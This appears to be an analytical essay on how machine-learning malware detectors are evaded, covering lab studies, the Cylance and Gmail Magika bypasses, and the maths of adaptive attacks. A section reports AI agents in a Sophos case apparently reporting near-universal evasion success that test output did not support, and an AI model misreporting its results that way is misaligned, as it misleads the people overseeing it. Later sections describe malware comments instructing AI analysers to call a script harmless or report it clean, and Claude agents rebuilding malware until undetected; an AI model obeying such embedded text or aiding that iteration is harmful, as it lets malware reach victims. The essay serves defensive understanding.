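The study's headline success rate of 99% comes from 72 of 73 runs, which would be about 15 programs. Those runs used the most restricted of several settings, in which the attacker could add very few calls, of only a few kinds. In the broadest setting, with more than 1,400 runs for each of two methods, the success rates were 57% and 65%. These lower figures are a better guide to how the attack performs on a wide range of malware.

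Digregorio and colleagues also tested the altered malware on a second detector. The attacker knew only that it used sequences of function calls. Between 47% and 63% of the runs evaded it, depending on the method and the threshold. But this detector was a poor stand-in for a product, because it failed to recognise the original malware reliably at the recommended false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The researchers therefore lowered its threshold, which gave false-alarm rates of 10% to 32.5%. Some of the results also rest on fewer than 100 runs.

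This study did check whether the malware still worked. The researchers compared the function calls in several runs of the original and altered programs and found the original behaviour intact in 89% of cases. They consider this a lower limit, because some differences may have been normal variation between runs. However, they counted an altered program as a success if it fooled the detector, even if it failed this check. The evasion rates may therefore overstate the share of altered malware that both evaded detection and kept working.

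Digregorio and colleagues tested two academic models and no antimalware products, so their experiment doesn't support their conclusion that current products are "very robust" because behaviour is difficult to disguise. It does show that detectors can be evaded even when they watch a program run.

### Old and weak targets

An attack is less impressive if the detector would have missed the malware anyway. Košťál and Jureček used several attack programs to produce 77,943 altered Windows files for a dataset. They report that 98.35% of the files in one group and 92.20% in the other evaded a model trained on the 2018 version of *EMBER*. But the model caught only 42.1% and 73.4% of the original malware in the two source collections.

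The dataset deliberately includes malware that the model already missed, so the reported percentages are not strict evasion rates, which count only malware that the detector would otherwise catch. The researchers also kept the best result from several attacks and left out any file on which every attack failed. The dataset may be useful for training better detectors, but these percentages are weak evidence of how a current product would perform.

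McFadden and colleagues avoided this mistake by attacking only apps that all seven types of detector had caught. But their detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed an average of 63.8% of unaltered malware from 2022 and 95.0% from 2024. Attackers facing one of these detectors a year or more after training often wouldn't need to disguise their malware.

As the detector aged, the remaining malware also became easier to disguise. REPLICANT succeeded 70.0% of the time on malware from the year the detector was trained and 95.4% on malware from three years later. Testing against an old detector can therefore exaggerate an attack's success, but the 70.0% rate shows that age doesn't explain most of REPLICANT's success.

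A more accurate detector is not necessarily harder to fool. McFadden and colleagues repeated the test with stricter labels, counting an app as malware only if at least four antivirus products flagged it, instead of two. The detectors then missed 46.9% of unaltered malicious apps from the following year, down from 63.8%, but REPLICANT's success rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. The researchers attribute the increase partly to the attacker's substitutes, which also became more accurate and so modeled the target better.

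## Have deployed detectors been fooled, and do real attackers try?

Researchers have fooled learned models in commercial use, including the core model of a well-known antivirus product and one that helps Gmail scan attachments. Criminals and spies also try to get malware past AI, but their known methods are simple. They add harmless text or keep changing a program until nothing flags it. There is little or no evidence that any of them uses the gradient-based attacks common in research papers.

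### An antivirus product that trusted a game

Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product for businesses, used a neural network to decide whether Windows programs were malicious. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber showed that most malware could pass as benign if it contained text from a particular online game. The team, who describe themselves as anything but AI experts, published their account as *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019).

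The network used about 7,000 features of each program to produce a score from −1,000 to 1,000, where a high score meant the program looked safe. The model ran on customers' computers, so the researchers could take apart their copy and score as many files as they liked. This gave them something close to white-box access. They read the product's code, looking for features that would be easy to change, and didn't use gradients.

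Many features recorded whether a program contained particular pieces of text. Text is easy to add without changing what a program does, but the researchers had to work out which text made the model more likely to call a program benign. They found a clue in a list of exceptions that could override the model's classification of a few dozen groups of programs, including a popular online game. Skylight Cyber guessed that Cylance had added the exceptions to correct the model's mistakes and had later retrained the model to classify the game correctly, which left it biased towards the game's text. If so, retraining the model to fix a false alarm made it much easier to get malware past it.

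The game's text worked like the settings window in the invented detector, but with a far larger weight. In one test, the researchers used a slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords. Cylance scored it −852 and caught it, though the researchers thought more than half of competing products would miss it. With the game's text added, the same tool scored 999. The researchers also ran altered programs on computers protected by Cylance, and no other part of the product stopped them. This showed that working malware could get past a complete product, which many laboratory attacks don't establish.

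*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory from the CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that tracks software flaws, gives two more estimates of how often the method worked.

| Who gave the figure | What it covers | Malware passed as benign |
|---|---|---|
| Skylight Cyber | Ten most common kinds of malware in May 2019 | 100% |
| Skylight Cyber | 384 malicious files from online collections | 88.54% |
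| CERT Coordination Center | The rate reported to it | About 85% |
| Cylance | Its own internal tests | 50% |

Of these four figures, only Cylance's 50% clearly comes from an experiment the researchers didn't run, and the advisory doesn't say which files Cylance used. The 88.54% is 340 of the 384 files, measured after the researchers had refined their method. The 85% is a reported figure that the CERT Coordination Center didn't test separately, and it probably describes the same work. The researchers had some interest in a high number, and Cylance had some interest in a low one. The 88.54% may also include a few files that Cylance would have missed without any changes to them, so the actual evasion rate could be a little lower.

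The difference between a 50% and a 90% rate matters less to an attacker who owns a copy of the product, because they can test each file first and use only those that pass. The CERT Coordination Center judged that finding a successful bypass would take little effort at either rate, and that an unskilled attacker could disguise a program without rewriting it.

### Three repairs and a warning

Cylance learned of the problem on July 18, 2019, the day Skylight Cyber published it, and sent customers an automatic update three days later. It described three repairs:

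- The software that reads each file now looks for tampering with features and stops it from affecting the score.
- The model now detects when certain features carry disproportionate weight.
- The model no longer uses the features that were easiest to tamper with.

The third repair may have led to more false alarms, because features that are easy to add can also help a model recognise harmless software, as the help text did in the invented detector.

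Cylance said it had fully fixed the vulnerability. The CERT Coordination Center was more doubtful, writing that "we do not expect an easy solution". It thought Cylance's update should block the particular text the researchers had used and make similar tricks harder to find. But it considered the model's reliance on a few details a common weakness of machine learning, and expected that attackers could still use the remaining features to evade detection. It also warned that the researchers' method for finding what made the model classify files as benign would probably work on other vendors' products.

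That warning rested partly on an analogy with similar neural networks that recognise faces and road scenes, which researchers had already deceived. The advisory's writers said they knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would make deception harder. The laboratory attacks using Windows, Android and connected-device malware have since shown that file structure does restrict attackers, but often not enough to stop them.

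In September 2019, Skylight Cyber reported that the method still worked on Cylance's home edition. Cylance had told Skylight that the business edition was fixed, but Skylight had no copy to test. By then Skylight had published the list of trusted text, so home users were more exposed than they had been in July.

### The model that sorts Gmail's attachments

The weak point in Gmail's malware detection was Magika, a neural network that helps identify file types and that Google has also released publicly. Nasr and colleagues, a team from Google and Google DeepMind, explain that Gmail first runs a fast signature scan on attachments. Magika and other tools then identify each file's type so that it can go to a specialist scanner, such as one for PDFs. If Magika mistakes a PDF for a Windows program, the file goes to a scanner that isn't designed to find malicious PDFs. An attacker can therefore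 avoid the part of the system that is hardest to fool by fooling Magika instead.

Magika identified file types 12% better than the earlier rules, measured by F1 score, and let Google send 11% more files to specialist scanners for malicious documents. It probably reduced accidental misses. But its designers had said openly that they hadn't built it to resist attack, and it gave attackers a new way to get malware past the scanners.

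Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of any file. The researchers suspected that Gmail used the exact model Google had published, and confirmed this by sending files through Gmail and comparing the results. They could then calculate gradients on their own copy to find the bytes that mattered most.

The first attack ignored whether an altered file would still open. On 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognised, changing five bytes was enough to cause a wrong answer 90% of the time. The second attack, tested on seven common formats, allowed only changes that kept a file valid and working. It needed 13 bytes to reach a 90% success rate, and it succeeded every time when there was no cap on the number of bytes. The inverse mapping problem, which hinders many attacks on calculated features, hardly arises here because Magika reads the bytes themselves.

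The 90% is the rate at which Magika got the file type wrong, not the share of malware that got through Gmail. The evidence on Gmail itself is a single demonstration. With the Gmail team's permission, the researchers sent a malicious PDF from one of their own accounts to another, and Gmail delivered it.

The researchers chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, so it would pass the signature stage. They also had to send it without the .pdf extension, because Gmail appears to route anything labelled as a PDF to the PDF scanner, regardless of Magika's result. Some recipients' computers would be unable to open such a file, and some people would be wary of it. The demonstration proves that fooling one component could defeat the whole system, but a single file can't show how often that would happen.

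### What Google changed

One remedy was to replace the published model with a different one kept private. Nasr and colleagues tried several versions of this. When they retrained the same design from a different random starting point, attacks developed on the public model succeeded much less often. With ten bytes changed, the success rate fell from 90% to 35%.

However, an attacker can train several substitute models on similar data and search for changes that fool all of them. Such changes are more likely to exploit something the private model has also learned. With enough substitutes, the attack became nearly as effective as one on the private model itself. Making the private model read slightly different parts of each file also helped at first, but an attacker with many substitutes again passed 90%. The researchers also tried adjusting the public model so that its gradients pointed in different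 directions from the private model's. This failed too, because an attacker can make substitutes in the same way.

They also tried adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked files. It helped only when the attacker changed no more bytes than the training had covered. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary files, from 99% to 97% when the training covered ten-byte changes and to below 90% when it covered 15-byte changes. At Gmail's scale, even the smaller drop would affect many people.

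The redesign that Google put into production scrambles the selected bytes before the model reads them. It works in blocks of 16 bytes, using a secret key and a single round of AES, a standard encryption method. The model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled blocks. An attacker without the key can still change the file, but can't easily predict how the change will affect the model's input. Full encryption would hide the patterns that the model needs, and accuracy fell sharply as the researchers added rounds. One round kept most of the accuracy and added less than a millionth of a second per file.

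The researchers tested the redesign against a well-resourced attacker who had trained 512 substitutes with other keys. That attacker now succeeded only 20% of the time when changing 50 bytes.

This result is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of 13 bytes and 90%, because the earlier attacker had an exact copy of Gmail's model and this one did not. Part of the improvement therefore comes from secrecy, and an attacker who obtained the model and the key could still succeed. The comparison with the failed remedies is more informative, because those attackers also lacked the private model and yet did well once they had trained enough substitutes.

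Malware authors can also usually change far more than fifty bytes. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found that changing a large number of bytes at random could still fool the redesigned model. An attacker able to submit very many test files might also get through. They aimed only to ensure that the public copy gave attackers no advantage and that the sorting model was no longer the weakest part of the system. Google deployed the change before they published, and they report that their original attacks no longer work on Gmail.

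### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The people who fooled Cylance and Gmail were researchers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security teams have therefore given little priority to defences against adversarial examples. Their reasoning is mainly economic. An attacker wants to steal money or get into a network, and fooling a model is at most one step towards that, so the attacker has little reason to pay for an elaborate attack if a cheap one works. Deployed systems also have several layers, many of which don't use machine learning, so an attack that fools only the model may fail at the next layer.

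At a conference in February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They had also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 samples. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small selection of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

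A competition in 2021 gave similar results. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, without seeing inside it. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied entirely on their own knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit, and the winners were the last. Researchers often judge an attack by how many queries it needs, but a criminal might prefer to use a few hundred more and finish sooner.

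This evidence has a gap because the phishing sample contained only pages that the detector could not classify with confidence. If a gradient-based attack had pushed a page's score well below the threshold, the detector would have classified the page as harmless with high confidence, and the sample would have excluded it. The database search has a similar weakness, because investigators can't tell from a finished file how its author chose the changes, and victims may never learn that a model made the mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues conceded at the end of their presentation that they could not yet prove their claim.

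More than three years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) made the same argument about network intrusion detectors. It cites Apruzzese's team for the lack of concrete evidence that attackers use gradients, so it isn't independent confirmation. It adds that attackers might not use them because outsiders normally can't see a deployed model's gradients or send it test queries. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely.

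Those obstacles were much lower for Cylance and Gmail. Cylance put its model on every customer's computer, and Google had published Magika. Nasr and colleagues accept that gradient attacks are rarely the easiest option, but they think one would have been a good choice for an attacker targeting Gmail. They add that an attacker could run much the same search without calculating gradients, by making random changes and keeping the best.

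The argument about gradients therefore concerns only how attackers find a disguise. Learned detectors can be easy to fool without gradients. Skylight Cyber needed only a good guess, and even random changes often succeeded in the Android experiments of McFadden and colleagues.

Within about seven months of the Cylance bypass being published, criminals were using a similar trick. Trend Micro's *Trickbot, Emotet Use Text About Trump to Evade Detection* (2020) describes samples from two widespread malware families with passages from news articles about Donald Trump added to them. Vitali Kremez, a security researcher who helped find the Trickbot samples, said their makers had added text typical of harmless software to get past machine-learning engines that examine files without running them. In the report *Malware tries to trump security software with POTUS impeachment*, Kremez compared the method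 to the Cylance bypass.

Kremez inferred the purpose, and malware authors had long padded their programs with harmless text in the hope that security software would classify them as safe. The same two families later switched to news about the coronavirus, and according to SC Magazine's *Coronavirus news being used to sneak malware past AV programs*, nobody knew how effective the padding was overall. But real criminals used this method, and it required no knowledge of the model.

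### Malware that AI agents rebuild until nothing flags it

Evading detectors by trial and error used to take attackers a lot of skilled work. Once a vendor learned to detect a piece of malware, someone had to find out what had triggered the detection, change the malware and test it again. AI agents can now do much of this.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an espionage operation that used its Claude models. Anthropic links the operators to Russian state espionage and says this is consistent with public reports connecting them to the group Midnight Blizzard. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of military drones.

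The operators had AI agents check whether security products detected their malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware, and they were designed to repeat this until it went undetected. The finished version then moved to a temporary server, ready for use against victims. People stepped in mostly to refine the agents' instructions. The operators did this with Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not Anthropic's more powerful Fable or Mythos models.

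This works like a black-box evasion attack. The agents only need to know whether a product raised an alarm, so it could succeed against a signature, a learned model or a mixture of both. A miss rate measured on last month's malware is a poor guide to how often a detector will miss files that have been through this process.

But Anthropic doesn't name the products or say that any of them used a learned detector. It refers to signatures and "static detections", which attackers have always had to work around. It doesn't mention gradients, and rebuilding malware in response to verdicts doesn't require them. It also doesn't say how many rebuilds the agents needed or how long the results stayed undetected. The case is strong evidence that a capable attacker has automated the search for undetected malware, but only suggestive evidence about learned detectors.

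Anthropic concludes that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now get around traditional detection faster than defenders can develop it. The operators don't seem to have relied on evasion alone. Some of their malware stopped a victim's computer from receiving security updates, so that new signatures would never arrive. This fits the economic argument, since blocking a detector's updates may take less effort than fooling it.

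A second case from 2026 names the products but gives more reason to doubt the results. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes a laboratory that an attacker built to test malware against security software from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Sophos, which sells one of the products, linked the work to ransomware and data theft. The attacker had separate test machines for the Sophos and CrowdStrike products and another with no such product for comparison. AI agents worked through more than 70 evasion techniques, collecting ideas from published security research, setting up tests and reporting on them.

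The agents at first reported that most attempts failed, but after several rounds of changes they reported almost universal success. The recorded test output that Sophos examined didn't necessarily support that conclusion. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) quotes Rafe Pilling, Sophos's director of threat intelligence, who thought hallucinations, in which a language model makes things up, had probably contributed to the difference, but said Sophos lacked the data to explain it fully.

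Sophos has an interest in concluding that the attacker did worse against its product than they believed. Still, its investigation began when one of the attacker's machines set off alerts, so the product evidently caught some of the malware. The discrepancy is also a reason for caution about the Russian operation, because its agents would have stopped too early if they mistook detected malware for undetected. Sophos found that people still directed the work and reviewed the results, while AI mainly coordinated tasks and supported experiments. Like Anthropic, Sophos doesn't say which part of each product the malware was meant to get past, so we can't tell from this case whether the attacker was fooling a learned model.

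### Text aimed at AI analysts

The clearest evidence that attackers deliberately target AI is that some malware now contains messages for language models. These models are a different kind of detector, and security teams increasingly give them suspicious files, as Microsoft does in Project Ire. Fetterman (2026) describes attackers' use of these messages in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, written for Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco.

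A language model that analyses a file receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together, as text. If the file contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it instead of treating it as evidence. This is called prompt injection. The sentence has no effect on the victim's computer, so adding it can't break the malware, as most other disguises can.

The first example, from January 2025, was a short script that gave an attacker remote control of a computer. It began with a comment telling AI systems that the script was harmless, only generated prime numbers and didn't need analysis. It contained no code for generating prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, Cisco Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four attackers. The scripts ranged from simple to advanced, which suggests that people copied the trick because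 it took no effort.

Fetterman counted 84 samples in four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026. In tests, the most successful techniques shifted the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs, so an average sample would presumably do worse. The 35% doesn't measure how much of such malware gets past a product, because a language model is usually only one of several steps.

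The trick can also expose the malware, because the message has to be in plain text for the model to read it. Defenders can search for that text, and few harmless programs would contain a note asking AI systems not to inspect them. Fetterman recommends building analysis tools that treat any text inside a file as evidence and never as an instruction.

In another version, the attacker tries to make the model refuse to answer. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine to download and install further malware. Its author had added a comment asking for help building a nuclear weapon. Language models are trained to decline such requests, and the attacker apparently hoped that an AI scanner would stop before reaching the malicious code.

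A refusal isn't a "benign" verdict, so whether it leads to a miss depends on the rest of the system. The trick works if the system lets a file through whenever the model gives no answer, but if such files go to a person or another detector, the comment only draws attention to the script. ESET doesn't report that the comment fooled a scanner or that the target was using one. Still, the attempt shows that the group expected AI analysis and tried to interfere with it.

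ESET also collected similar cases from malicious software packages, which attackers publish hoping that programmers will install them. One package contained an instruction to report it as clean. Another repeated a phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that a model would reach its limit on input text before it got to the harmful part.

These messages are adversarial examples too, and they make it hard to argue that real attackers ignore AI defences. They also support the narrower claim about gradients, since each is a sentence or two that anyone could write.

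### How much AI-linked malware reaches real computers

A few striking cases can make a practice look more common than it is. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, tried to measure how much malware linked to AI turns up in ordinary use. Unit 42 collected 405 malicious files and found 12 of them (3%) in records from customers' computers. Between 15 and 20 appeared in records of files that customers' security software had forwarded for sandbox analysis.

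Most of the other files had never been used in an attack. Some were researchers' demonstrations that pointed only at the author's own machine or demanded ransom to an address from which nobody could collect it. Others came from companies testing their own defences. Unit 42 reports that all 12 files found on customers' computers raised alerts and that its products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. It concludes that AI has changed how people write malware but hasn't made it harder to detect.

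Unit 42 counted any malware with some connection to AI, even ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in its filename, whether or not its makers had tried to fool a learned detector. A low share of such files on real computers therefore doesn't mean that evasion attacks are rare, and Palo Alto Networks' success in blocking them doesn't mean that the company's models would resist a determined attempt at evasion.

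The records from customers' computers are also older than the publication date suggests. They cover December 2024 to June 2025, so they end before the Russian operation and the other cases that came to light in 2026. They all come from customers of one company, which did the counting itself and has an interest in showing that its products work.

The count also misses altered files, because Unit 42 searched for exact copies of the 405 files using a fingerprint that changes whenever a single byte does. If AI agents rebuild a piece of malware, the search won't find the new version. The list also couldn't include malware that nobody had yet recognised. The count is therefore good evidence that most known samples of AI-linked malware were experiments, at least until mid-2025, but much weaker evidence about attackers who change their files before each use.

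Even among the 12 files, one got past an early check. It posed as a recipe app and reached more than 50 organisations. Its makers had given it a valid-looking digital signature, a common mark of legitimate software, which at first kept the static detector from flagging it. Other layers of the product caught it because the signer was unusual and the contents looked packed or encrypted, and a sandbox analysis then confirmed that it was malicious.

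## Why does a measured miss rate stop being reliable once attackers adapt?

The average miss rate on a test set predicts fairly well how often a detector will miss malware whose makers never check it against that detector. But an adaptive attacker watches how the detector responds, changes the malware until a variant passes, and sends that variant. The average is then a poor guide to the chance of a miss.

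### Average-case and worst-case miss rates

Let *m*(*z*) be 1 if the detector passes a malicious program *z* and 0 if it blocks it. The ordinary miss rate is the average of *m*(*z*) over the test set. Now let *A*(*z*) be all the working versions of *z* that an attacker could make, including the original. The worst-case miss rate is the average of

max *m*(*z*′), over all *z*′ in *A*(*z*).

Once attackers adapt, the miss rate that matters is the share of malicious programs with at least one working version that gets past the detector. It can't be lower than the ordinary miss rate, and it can be far higher. Every detector had caught all the Android apps that McFadden and colleagues used in their attack, so the ordinary miss rate on those apps was zero, but the attack got 78.8% of them through.

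*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, treats robustness and ordinary performance as separate measures of progress. The Android detectors trained with stricter labels support this distinction, since they missed less malware but were easier to evade.

Researchers can't list every working version of a program, so they run particular attacks and count the successes. This gives only a lower limit on the worst-case miss rate. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) explains that a result against one fixed attack is relevant only to the extent that the attack would find evasive inputs if they existed.

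Combining the results of several attacks badly can also understate the miss rate. Suppose three attacks each get 30% of malware past a detector, but each succeeds on different files. The highest success rate for a single attack is 30%, yet an attacker who tries all three gets 90% through. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, therefore recommends taking the worst result for each file across all attacks, then averaging over the files.

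Even that average may understate the risk. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that average robustness gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack. An attacker with several programs that would do the same job can pick the one that is easiest to disguise.

### Three hundred tries

The inputs to the calculations that follow are illustrative, not measurements. If each new variant has an independent chance *p* of passing, the chance that at least one of *n* variants passes is

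1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1% and 300 variants, the chance that the detector misses at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An attacker would have an even chance after 69 variants. Halving the miss rate to 0.5% only doubles the number of variants needed for a 95% chance, to about 600. The extra variants matter little if software rebuilds the malware, as it did in the Russian espionage operation that Anthropic described.

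Because real variants aren't independent, an attacker who learns from each verdict may need fewer of them to get one past the detector, but the number needed can also be much higher. In an extreme case, 1% of malicious programs might pass in every version and the other 99% in none, so trying 300 variants of one program would work no better than trying one.

The results of McFadden and colleagues show signs of both effects. Their attack evaded detection 78.8% of the time within twenty tries, using an average of 7.4 tries per app. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that evasion rate would imply a chance of about 7.5% per try and an average of 10.6 tries per app. The lower average suggests that many apps evaded detection within a few tries, while nearly every try failed for a minority.

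### When one attack in ten is adaptive

Most attackers may never test their malware against the detector they will face. Suppose that 90% of attacks are ordinary and face a miss rate of 5%, while 10% are adaptive and face a miss rate of 80%. The overall miss rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 4.5% + 8% = 12.5%.

Adaptive attacks, a tenth of the total, account for 8 of those 12.5 percentage points, or 64% of all misses. The table shows the results for other shares of adaptive attacks, with the same two miss rates.

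| Adaptive share of attacks | Overall miss rate | Share of misses from adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 1% | 5.75% | 14% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 64% |
| 30% | 27.5% | 87% |

A vendor that looks only at its test set would see a 5% miss rate in every row. It might also focus on ordinary malware when reducing misses on adaptive attacks would help more. If one attack in ten is adaptive, halving the miss rate on ordinary malware lowers the overall rate from 12.5% to 10.25%, while halving the miss rate on adaptive attacks lowers it to 8.5%.

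The 80% is close to what McFadden's team achieved against academic detectors, but nobody has measured the equivalent figure for products under real attack. The share of adaptive attacks is even less certain, because investigators usually can't tell from a finished file whether its maker tested it first. That share is also unlikely to stay fixed, because as a detector blocks more ordinary malware, its makers have more reason to start testing.

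### Two detectors with the same weakness

Security teams often add a second detector to catch what the first one misses. The chance that both miss a file is

P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If two detectors each miss 5% of malware and their errors are independent, together they miss 5% × 5%, or 0.25%. If they share a weakness that makes the second miss everything the first does, together they still miss 5%. If the second misses a fifth of what the first misses, together they miss 1%.

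Engineers came to distrust the independence assumption well before learned detectors existed. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of an anti-missile program from one specification. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. In a million random tests, 23 versions gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. Yet several versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed together. The students also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

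Antivirus products show the same pattern. For *Diversity for Security* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues submitted 1,599 malicious Windows programs, which decoy computers had collected in 2008, daily to the signature engines of 32 products. No single engine caught everything. After the researchers dropped the six worst engines, almost a quarter of the possible pairs caught everything, as did over half of the groups of three.

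In a longer analysis, *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (2012), the same team found that pairing the engines cut the average miss rate roughly tenfold. The published miss rates imply that the reduction would have been more than twentyfold if the engines' errors had been independent. Some malware was hard for even the best engines to detect. The team counted a file as caught if either engine flagged it. They had no harmless files to test, so the study doesn't show how many extra false alarms a pair would raise.

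The errors of the four commercial detectors in the Oak Ridge test were even further from independent. Based on each detector's miss rate, about 9% of the malware would have gone undetected by all four if their errors had been independent, but 37% actually did.

Shared technology is one reason antivirus products make the same errors. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that combines antivirus verdicts into family names, treats matching verdicts from related products as a single vote because some vendors own several brands or copy one another's results. *MalDICT* (2023) counts 11 products in its data that use the Bitdefender engine to some degree. But *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) cites a study of about 80 engines that found some highly correlated groups but no overall consensus.

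Shared training data can have the same effect even when vendors build their models separately. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies the chance that every one of several models gets the same case wrong. Its examples are decisions such as loans, where every bank may turn down the same applicant for the same mistaken reason. The paper distinguishes mistakes that come from random choices made during training, which training another model on the same data may correct, from mistakes that come from a gap in the data, which every model trained on that data is likely to make.

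A malware detector's training data might contain no examples of a rare family. If one file in 10,000 belongs to the family and a vendor collects 10,000 files at random, there is about a 37% chance that the collection includes none from it. The vendor would need roughly 4.6 times as many files to reduce that chance to 1%. Ten models trained on the smaller collection would all lack the same examples. If the family is new, there may be no examples to collect.

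Using two detectors with independent errors lengthens an adaptive attacker's search but doesn't prevent it from succeeding. By the retry formula, an attacker facing one detector with a 5% miss rate has a 95% chance of success after 59 variants. Against both detectors, with a joint miss rate of 0.25%, the same chance takes about 1,200 variants. An attacker who can test against both may be willing to try that many, but one who can test against only the first gains much less from retrying.

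### One file, many victims

An attacker who has found an evasive file can use it wherever the same model runs with the same settings. Suppose 1,000 organisations each receive one malicious file, and each has a detector that misses 5% of malware. If the detectors err independently, the number of organisations that suffer a miss will usually be close to 50. If all 1,000 run the same model and receive the same file, there is a 5% chance that the file gets past every detector, and otherwise they all catch it.

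The average is 50 in both cases, as long as the attacker picks the file without testing it. An attacker who tests files first can turn the 5% chance into a near certainty and get past all 1,000 detectors. The search also takes little testing per victim, since 300 trial variants spread over 1,000 victims is less than one trial each.

This is a version of an older argument about software monoculture, the use of the same software on most computers. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made it about Microsoft Windows, which then ran on the great majority of personal computers, in *CyberInsecurity*. They argued that spare copies of a system guard against random faults, but not against an attack that can reach every copy and exploit the same flaw in each. They recommended using different systems. An industry association that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings published the report, but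 the argument doesn't depend on who the dominant vendor is.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) applied the idea to decisions such as hiring. They proved that when many organisations adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if that algorithm is more accurate than any alternative for each organisation alone. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani (2022) found in experiments on fairness datasets that sharing training data reliably made different systems fail the same people, while sharing a base model had mixed effects. Neither paper tested malware detectors.

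*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a quick analogy with farming doesn't establish that monoculture is bad, and that some considerations favour it. In malware detection, for example, a vendor can protect every customer by correcting a shared model once. Detectors also vary in quality, and an attacker who needs only one victim can look for the organisation with the weakest one. Replacing a good shared model with a mixture of worse ones could therefore make that attack easier. Diversity helps most against an attacker who wants to reach many organisations with one file.

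### What can stop an adaptive attacker

The retry calculation assumes that failed attempts cost nothing. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that in security this is usually wrong, because a flagged attempt can lead to a suspended account or a blocked address. They write the attacker's cost as

*Q*_total × *c*₀ + *Q*_flagged × *c*_flagged,

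where *Q*_total and *Q*_flagged are the numbers of all queries and of flagged ones, *c*₀ is the small cost of any query, and *c*_flagged is the much larger extra cost of being caught. In attacks on an image classifier that returned only its verdict, half or more of the queries were flagged. The researchers designed stealthier attacks that cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. One of these needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries, which would pay off only if being flagged cost roughly 1,000 times as much as an ordinary query.

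Exposure can matter a great deal. Suppose each variant has a 1% chance of passing and each failure has a chance *d* of ending the attack, perhaps because the vendor identifies the attacker. With no limit on tries, the chance of eventual success is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*).

If *d* is 1%, the attacker succeeds about half the time instead of almost always. If *d* is 10%, the attacker succeeds 9% of the time. But at the same *d*, an attacker whose variants each have a 10% chance of passing would still succeed 53% of the time, so exposure limits a blind search much more than a skilled one.

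It also deters only attackers whose failed attempts somebody sees. Skylight Cyber and Nasr and colleagues avoided exposure by working on their own copies of the models. A private copy is less safe for the attacker if the product reports back to its vendor. Alerts from one test machine, for example, led Sophos to the malware-testing laboratory.

Limiting queries reduces the number of tries an attacker gets. If each variant has a 1% chance of evading detection, cutting the attacker from 300 tries to 20 reduces the chance of success from 95% to 18%. Yet McFadden and colleagues' attack usually succeeded within that limit, after learning on a substitute model that the target's owner couldn't control. An attacker may also get around a limit by using several accounts, though Debenedetti and colleagues note that buying accounts adds to the cost.

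Later layers may catch a file that the first detector passes, so the 80% in the mixture calculation may overstate how many adaptive attacks do harm. Suppose a second layer stops 90% of the ordinary malware that gets past the first but only half of the adaptive malware. The overall miss rate falls from 12.5% to 4.45%, but adaptive attacks now cause 90% of the remaining misses, up from 64%. The benefit depends on the second layer not sharing the first one's weakness and on the file reaching it, which a staged detector doesn't guarantee.

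When Nasr and colleagues tried to attach a file ending in ".exe", Gmail's interface blocked it before it reached the file-sorting model. But the malicious PDF they sent without its extension still opened on a computer running Ubuntu Linux, so Gmail's other checks made the attack less convenient without preventing it.

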